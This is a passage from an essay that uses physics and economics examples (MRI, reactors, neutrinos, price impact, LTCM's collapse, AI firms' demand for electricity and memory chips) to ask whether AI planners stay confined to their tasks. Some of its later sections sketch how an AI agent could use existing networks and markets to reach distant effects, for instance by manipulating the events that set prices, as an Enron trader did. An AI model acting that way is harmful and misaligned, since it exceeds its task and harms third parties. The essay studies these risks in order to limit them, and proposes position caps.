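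In a magnetic field, a proton's axis circles around the direction of the field like that of a tilted spinning top. Purcell (1952), in *Research in nuclear magnetism*, relates the frequency f of this motion to the strength of the field, H₀. The relation is

f = μH₀/(hI)

where μ is the strength of the nuclear magnet, h is Planck's constant and I is the nuclear spin, which is 1/2 for a proton. In a hospital scanner with a field of 3 tesla, f is about 128 million turns per second.

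Heat almost completely scrambles the directions of the protons. *Detecting biomarkers by dynamic nuclear polarization enhanced magnetic resonance* puts the surplus of protons aligned with a 3 tesla field at 10 in a million, or about 500,005 aligned with the field for every 499,995 aligned against it. The scanner detects only this difference.

To do so, it first tips the protons with a radio pulse. Suppose the pulse's magnetic field is 10 millionths of a tesla, 300,000 times weaker than the main field. At the right frequency, the pulse tips the protons by 90 degrees in about 0.6 milliseconds. The protons circle the main field about 75,000 times in that time, and the pulse pushes them slightly further on every turn. If its frequency were wrong by 1 per cent, the pushes would soon fall out of step with the protons' motion, and the protons would never tip by more than about 0.04 degrees.

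The scanner also relies on accumulation. *Rapid lung ventilation MRI using parahydrogen-induced polarization of propane gas* explains that most clinical imaging is restricted to the protons in water and fat because they are highly concentrated. A cubic millimetre of tissue contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them, so even a surplus of 10 in a million amounts to about 500 trillion protons.

When protons are scarce or experimenters want to study another nucleus, they can prepare a sample in advance. *Technologies and Strategies for Metabolic and Molecular Imaging With Hyperpolarized MRI* reports methods that raise the surplus from about 0.00025 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent.

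Resonance works here because the protons are nearly isolated. Purcell described a crystal in which nuclear spins were "coupled so weakly to the lattice" that they took about half a minute to settle. In water, molecules stay neighbours for only about 10⁻¹¹ seconds, so their disturbances average out and the resonance is very sharp. Weak coupling protects a subsystem such as these protons from random disturbances, which keeps its frequency steady and makes it easier to control for anyone who can send a signal at that frequency.

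### What the record is evidence for

In all these cases, a boundary that held in nature failed after people had a reason and the means to build an amplifier. Natural disturbances have no aim, so a boundary's survival for billions of years is little evidence of how it will hold up against an engineer. The builders of reactors and scanners knew which coupling they wanted and worked for years to enlarge it, whereas Thompson's evolved circuit came to use its couplings by accident. Technology is therefore some of the best available evidence about what capable planners do to weak couplings.

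This record is biased, however, because couplings that nobody managed to amplify never became technologies. We therefore can't infer from a list of inventions what share of weak couplings can be amplified. The planners were also whole communities of scientists and engineers, often funded by governments. A single AI with a modest budget may be a much weaker planner.

A defender of natural boundaries can add that amplifiers are rare among possible arrangements of matter. Geologists know of only one natural nuclear reactor, at Oklo in Gabon. The IAEA (2018), the United Nations' nuclear agency, reports that investigators found it because uranium from the mine was 0.717 per cent uranium-235, the fissile type, instead of the usual 0.720. The deposit had to be rich, thick and old, and it needed water to slow the neutrons. Age mattered because, as Scientific American's *The Workings of an Ancient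 Nuclear Reactor* explains, uranium-235 made up about 3 per cent of uranium two billion years ago, but its share is now too low for any deposit to become a reactor.

Oklo is good evidence that natural processes seldom build amplifiers, but weaker evidence about planners, because a planner doesn't try arrangements at random. Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction with today's uranium, which cannot sustain one in the ground, by placing it in a carefully spaced lattice in very pure graphite.

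The pile contained about 350 tonnes of graphite and 42 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, worth about $1 million at the time. ChemTeam's *The First Atomic Pile*, an eyewitness history, calls getting k above 1 "a complex and difficult problem". Other people can often see such preparations, and inspectors today look for unusual purchases of such materials. But preparations give warning only if somebody is watching for them. Fermi's team built the pile in a disused rackets court on a university campus in the middle of Chicago, and the public learned of it only after the war.

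Technologies that amplify weak couplings are also modular. A reactor couples nuclei to everyday machinery through a few controlled channels in one place, and uranium elsewhere is unaffected. An MRI scanner stands in a shielded room because stray radio waves would otherwise overwhelm its signal. Engineers thus build new boundaries around the couplings they strengthen, and most of the old boundary remains. This limits accidental damage, but a planner seeking one particular effect may need only one channel.

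### Couplings that nobody has put to work

Some weak couplings are still hard to use despite far more effort. Neutrinos pass through the whole Earth with hardly any loss, so they could in principle carry messages to places that radio cannot reach. *Demonstration of Communication using Neutrinos* (Stancil et al., 2012) reports sending a message this way at about 0.1 bits per second, with an error rate below 1 per cent. The message travelled 1.035 kilometres, including 240 metres through earth, according to *Direct Neutrino Communication Through the Earth* (2026).

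*Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) puts the beam's power draw at 400 kilowatts, which works out to about 4 million joules per bit. A radio sending a million bits per second on one watt needs a millionth of a joule per bit. Even a slow neutrino link to a submarine would need about 65 megawatts.

The obstacle is how few neutrinos the receiver detects, rather than ignorance. In *The Operational Resistance of Neutrinos* (2026), a typical long-distance link yields an average of only a few hundredths of a detected neutrino per pulse. At 0.03 per pulse, the receiver would detect an average of about one neutrino in 33 pulses, with a 37 per cent chance of detecting none. Electronics can amplify the signal from a neutrino that hits something in the detector, but nobody knows how to make the others interact with it. The only remedies are more neutrinos and a bigger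 detector, and both are expensive.

Gravitational waves are harder still to use. Since 2015 physicists have detected them from colliding black holes, using detectors with 4-kilometre arms that register changes in length much smaller than a proton. Better detectors have let people observe across this boundary, but no one has a practical way to send a useful signal across it. A 490-tonne steel beam, 20 metres long and spinning about four and a half times a second, would radiate only about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ watts.

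These examples show that intelligence alone doesn't make every coupling usable. A planner would also need enormous amounts of energy or matter, unless it found a mechanism that physicists have missed. Hulthén's question is a reason for some caution, since nuclear magnetism also once looked useless. However, neutrinos and gravitational waves are poor models for the boundary between an enzyme laboratory and a bank, because people and computers connect those two and respond strongly to faint signals.

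### How fast a boundary could fail

How long a boundary lasts depends on how long the amplifier takes to build and how fast it then works. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. By 25 January 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard was writing to a financier about it, according to the Nuclear Museum's history of nuclear fission, but the first reactor did not run until December 1942. A much larger reactor in Tennessee was running within a year of that, because its builders knew that the method worked.

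Once an amplifier exists, its effect can grow slowly or almost instantly. The power of Fermi's pile doubled roughly every two minutes, because k was so close to 1 that growth depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge seconds after a fission. In a bomb, each doubling takes about 12 billionths of a second, some ten billion times less. Most of the energy also comes at the very end:

| Doublings | Time elapsed | Energy released so far, as TNT |
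|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 millionths of a second | 17 milligrams |
| 60 | 0.75 millionths | 18 kilograms |
| 70 | 0.875 millionths | 18 tonnes |
| 80 | 1 millionth | about 18,500 tonnes |

Three-quarters of the way through, the reaction has released only a millionth of its final energy. Someone who judged a boundary by the damage so far would have almost no warning. Fermi's team could predict well in advance when k would reach 1, because they measured how strongly the unfinished pile multiplied neutrons as they added each layer.

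When amplifying a coupling takes tonnes of new material, people have months or years during construction to notice and respond. When the amplifier already exists, they can have almost no time. Robert Morris's 1988 program was also a chain reaction, but the computers and the network were already in place, so he only had to write the code. If each infected machine infects one more every hour, a single copy becomes more than 65,000 in 16 hours. An AI agent with internet access would start from a similar position, because other people have already built the networks, payment systems and automated factories that could amplify its actions.

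## When does an actor become too large for its market?

Markets already connect people and factories all over the world, so an AI with money could have distant effects without building an amplifier. Most buyers can ignore nearly all of these connections. Someone who buys a loaf of bread needs to know its price, but not what the purchase will do to wheat farmers, because one loaf makes no measurable difference to them. A government that buys a tenth of the world's wheat has to consider how its purchase will affect farmers, other buyers and the price.

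### One market at a time

In partial equilibrium analysis, an economist studies one market and assumes that nothing outside it changes. In general equilibrium analysis, she solves for all prices together, because each market can affect the others. Alfred Marshall developed the first approach and Léon Walras the second, both in the late nineteenth century.

Imagine a frost that would add £1 to the price of a kilo of coffee if the price of tea stayed the same. Some coffee drinkers switch to tea, and each extra £1 on coffee adds 10p to tea. Dearer tea then sends some people back to coffee, and each extra £1 on tea adds 10p to coffee. The full rise in the price of coffee, p, satisfies

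p = 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × p

which gives about £1.01. An economist who ignores tea is therefore wrong by only 1 per cent, although the coupling is 10 per cent, because the effect has to cross the boundary twice before it returns to coffee. But if 20 other drinks each had the same link with coffee, the rise would be £1.25.

Ando and Simon meant their theorem to justify this kind of shortcut. Fisher and Ando (1962) presented the theorem and an extension of it to other social scientists in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*. "Ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal". They warned that a study may have little bearing on real problems if it holds constant things that actually respond to what it studies. They gave as an example the division of social science into disciplines, each of which takes as given what another studies.

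The original theorem requires the links between groups of variables to be weak in both directions. The extension also covers groups linked strongly in one direction and weakly in the other. For example, the price of wheat strongly affects a baker's costs, but her purchases hardly affect the price.

The return link must be weaker when more accuracy is required. Fisher and Ando point out that for any standard short of perfection, some strength above zero is weak enough. So a threshold exists, but the return link in a given market may still exceed it. Their theorems apply to linear systems, though Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, found similar long-run results for one class of nonlinear price systems.

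Time scales matter here too. According to Schlicht, Marshall based his distinction between short and long periods on informally treating fast variables as if they had already settled.

Simon believed that the price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods and a few aggregates, such as the average price level. He made an exception for household consumption, which matters when many firms act at once. A bakery that cuts its wages loses few customers, because its own staff buy little of its bread. But if every employer cuts wages, households have less to spend on everything and the bakery's sales fall too, so a calculation that is right for one employer can be badly wrong for all of them together. John Maynard Keynes made this argument in 1936, after neoclassical theory had failed to explain the Great Depression, as Uneasy Money's *Archive for the 'partial equilibrium' Category* puts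 it.

### How much an order moves the price

Economists call a trader who is too small to affect prices a price taker. Stock markets show how quickly a growing trader stops being one, because exchanges record every trade. On average, an order to buy Q shares raises the price by about

I = Y σ √(Q/V)

where V is the number of shares that everyone trades in a day, σ is the typical daily price movement (the volatility), and Y is a number close to 1. An order to sell lowers the price by the same amount. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, reviews evidence for this square-root law from shares, currencies, options and Bitcoin.

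The table applies it to a share with a volatility of 2 per cent and $100 million of trading a day, taking Y as 1. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and the price follows the same square-root path as they buy. The average price they pay therefore exceeds the starting price by two-thirds of the final change. The last column shows this cost.

| Size of order | Share of daily volume | Price change | Cost of moving the price |
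|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | about $1 |
| $1 million | 1% | 0.2% | about $1,300 |
| $10 million | 10% | 0.63% | about $42,000 |
| $100 million | 100% | 2% | about $1.3 million |

An order 100 times as large costs 1,000 times as much. The last row is an extrapolation, since researchers typically observe the law only up to about 10 per cent of daily volume (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026, *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*).

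Within that range the evidence is strong. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. They estimated the power of Q separately for 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one of two periods. The estimates averaged 0.489 and varied about as much as they would by chance if the true value were always 0.5. The average was almost the same for 1,293 individual traders.

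The size of Y is less certain. It averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo stocks, while Bouchaud gives about 0.5 for American ones. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) finds 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after a correction for bias, but these estimates rely on orders reconstructed from anonymous data. With Y at 0.5, every price change and cost in the table would be half as large.

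Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. Trades seem to move prices even when the buyer knows nothing about where the price is heading. Bouchaud works at Capital Fund Management, a hedge fund that placed purely random trades as an experiment in 2010 and 2011, and he reports that their short-term impact was the same as that of its ordinary trades. This suggests that the impact isn't just informed buyers anticipating rises that would have happened anyway. Bouchaud and colleagues also explain that spreading an order over ten times as long leaves its impact about the same.

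Under the square-root law, a trader who can tolerate an error of 0.1 per cent in the price can treat it as fixed for orders up to roughly (0.1/2)², or 0.25 per cent, of daily volume. That is a twentieth of the 5 per cent limit that would apply if impact grew in proportion to the order and reached the same 2 per cent at full volume. Bouchaud recalls that in the 1980s people thought an order for 2 per cent of daily volume might move the price by 0.01 per cent, whereas the formula gives 0.28 per cent. They discovered their mistake in the crash of October 1987, when many funds followed the same rule of selling as prices fell.

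Much of this impact fades after the order is complete, but a substantial part lasts. Bouchaud reports an estimate by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that buying $1 of a company's shares raises its market value by about $1 in the long run, and that putting $1 into the whole stock market raises its value by about $5. Standard models predict a rise of about one cent.

### The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

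Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund founded in 1994. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes its business as arbitrage on an unprecedented scale. Arbitrage here means seeking low-risk profits from price differences between similar assets.

In a typical trade of this kind, a fund might find two nearly identical bonds priced at $100 and $99.50. It buys the cheaper bond and sells borrowed copies of the more expensive one. If the gap closes, the fund earns 50 cents, whether bond prices in general have risen or fallen. The trade is designed to be isolated from the rest of the economy. The profit is small, so the fund borrows heavily to multiply it.

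*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gives the main facts about what followed. LTCM earned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions as large as before. It then had $4.8 billion of capital to support assets of about $125 billion, more than 25 times as much. It also held futures contracts on over $500 billion and swaps (agreements to exchange payments) on over $750 billion. These sums greatly exceed what it could have lost, but they show how extensive its trading was.

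About 80 per cent of the positions on Long-Term Capital Management's balance sheet were in the government bonds of seven rich countries. The fund had more than 60,000 trades in North America, Europe and Asia, and its managers maintained that the risk was similar to owning American shares without borrowing. Yet several of its futures positions were more than 5 per cent of all outstanding contracts in their markets, and a few were well above 10 per cent. These positions were even larger relative to daily trading volume.

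On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones that were easy to sell. The price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider in many markets at once. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, which left it with $2.3 billion of capital. It held about $125 billion of assets, so a further fall of less than 2 per cent in their value would have wiped it out.

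A heavily indebted owner can link markets that otherwise have little to do with each other. Suppose a fund has $4 of its own money and $100 of assets, half in American mortgages and half in Japanese bonds, and its lenders let it hold assets worth up to 25 times its capital. If the mortgages lose 1 per cent, its capital falls to $3.50, which supports only $87.50 of assets. It has to sell $12 worth, probably including some Japanese bonds, even though only the mortgages lost value. A fund without debts would not have had to sell anything after the same loss.

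LTCM could not sell without adding to its losses, because its positions were large and buyers were scarce. Other firms had copied many of its trades and were trying to sell the same things. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and by 21 September it was close to running out of cash. On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but contributed no money.

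LTCM had warned that a default could cost its 17 largest trading partners a combined $3 billion to $5 billion. Some of the rescuers expected to lose $300 million to $500 million each if it defaulted. Forced sales could also have lowered the value of assets held by people who had never dealt with the fund. These losses did not happen, so their size remains an estimate. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought a default in calmer markets might have had different effects.

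The fund's models underestimated how closely different markets would move together, a mistake that could have ruined a much smaller fund with the same leverage. They also underestimated "the effect of their own positions in markets", which matters only for a large trader. LTCM had isolated each trade from ordinary price changes, but the trades were still exposed to LTCM's own need to sell.

### When one industry matters to the whole economy

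Size matters for industries too. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity affects total output according to a simple rule:

percentage change in output = (industry's sales / GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

Hulten's theorem implies that if an industry's sales equal 4 per cent of GDP and its productivity falls by 1 per cent, the economy loses about 0.04 per cent of its output. An economist can estimate this loss without knowing who buys from whom, because the industry's sales already include what other industries buy from it. The theorem therefore supports the hope that most industries matter little to the whole economy.

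David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 how far this can fail for large shocks. The theorem gives the effect of a small change, but an industry's importance can grow as its product becomes scarce. Electricity is a good example because a factory can't run its machines on extra labour instead. In a simplified economy that spends 4 per cent of its income on electricity and has a fixed supply of everything else, let x be the share of the electricity that remains after a shock. If people can replace electricity fairly easily, output is

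x^0.04

If they find it very hard to replace, output might be

(0.96 + 0.04/x⁴)^(−1/4)

Economists measure the ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the first formula and 0.2 in the second.

| Fall in electricity supply | Loss of output if it is fairly easy to replace | Loss of output if it is very hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
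| 50% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 80% | 6% | 56% |

The two economies respond almost identically to a small shortage, so nobody could tell them apart using data from years with only small shortages. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for this kind of effect almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

Daron Acemoglu, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues studied in 2012 how industries that supply many others can affect the output of a whole economy. If 100 industries each have sales of 1 per cent of GDP and independent productivity swings of 10 per cent, the swings largely average out, and their combined effect on output is typically only 1 per cent. But if one industry supplies nearly all the others and has sales of 30 per cent of GDP, its swings alone move output by 3 per cent. This agrees with Hulten's theorem, since such a supplier has large sales, but it undermines the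 assumption economists had often made that single industries are too small to matter.

A hub can also connect rivals. In 2008 the head of Ford asked Congress to support General Motors and Chrysler, because their failure could have bankrupted the parts suppliers that all three companies used.

### AI companies as buyers

The largest technology companies can now move prices in some markets they depend on. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That equals more than 2 per cent of American GDP, though some of the money is spent abroad and not all of it goes to AI.

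Data centres' share of the electricity market depends on where one draws the market's boundary. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. In Ireland the share was 22 per cent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* puts the capacity of the largest single AI site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. That is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, which is negligible in the world market but significant in a city's.

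PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available. The price in its main auction rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion cost to data centres, including some not yet built. Households that never use AI pay part of this through their electricity bills.

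AI companies also compete for memory chips with even more distant buyers, such as makers of phones and cars, who cannot easily replace the chips. In October 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that set a target of 900,000 silicon wafers of memory a month, which press reports put at about 40 per cent of world output. The target was not a firm order, but AI servers were already taking a growing share of production. In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in one quarter. New factories should eventually bring prices down, but they take years to build.

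### Large companies and large planners

This spending doesn't show that an AI planner has become large, because the size that matters for confinement is that of the resources the planner itself directs. Company boards decided to build the data centres, and electricity would be just as expensive if the computers inside could only label photographs. An AI agent with a $10,000 trading account is a price taker even if the company that trained it is worth a trillion dollars.

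A planner's domain grows with its resources as well as its horizon. A company can make a planner large enough to affect a market by giving it an ordinary job. An AI that schedules the work of a 946-megawatt data centre, and has to keep its electricity bill low, may change the local price of power when it delays a large batch of work. To do the job well, it has to predict how power stations and other customers will respond, although its instructions mention only computing jobs. A scheduler for one office's computers could treat the price as given.

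Many small planners can also have the combined effect of a large one. Suppose a million people use the same model to trade, and it advises all of them to buy $1,000 of the same share on the same day. The orders total $1 billion, and if the share's daily volume is $10 billion, the square-root law gives a price rise of about 0.6 per cent. Each copy of the model can correctly predict that the order it recommends will have a negligible effect and still be wrong about the price, because the other copies are giving the same advice.

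### A planner told to make money in one market

Price impact limits how much a planner can earn from trading one company's shares. Suppose a planner correctly expects the share in the earlier table to rise by 0.5 per cent. It gains by buying more until its own orders have raised the price by that much, which happens at 6.25 per cent of daily volume, or $6.25 million. Its profit is about $10,400, ignoring the cost of selling again. A planner with $10 million and one with $10 billion would both stop there.

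The richer planner then has nearly all its money left and nothing useful to do with it in that market, so even a weak coupling to something outside is worth using. The planner might trade other shares, as most investors do, or it could profit by changing the events that determine the price. Human traders have done this. In January 2001, on a day when parts of California had blackouts, a trader at the energy company Enron asked the operator of a power plant in Las Vegas to find a reason to shut it down. Enron profited from high electricity prices, and shutting down the plant was the easiest way to raise them.

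A larger position also makes such actions more rewarding. If lobbying, a rumour or a power cut would move an asset's price by 1 per cent, a planner that owns $10,000 of it could gain at most $100, which is hardly worth the effort, while one that owns $1 billion could gain $10 million.

People who want a trading planner to stay in its market therefore have good reason to limit its positions. Regulators already set such limits for human traders in some futures markets. LTCM's history suggests that the limit should cover everything the planner controls, including what it buys with borrowed money. If many copies of one model trade, the limit should apply to their combined position. A fixed profit target also helps, provided the planner can reach it with orders small enough to leave the price almost unchanged.
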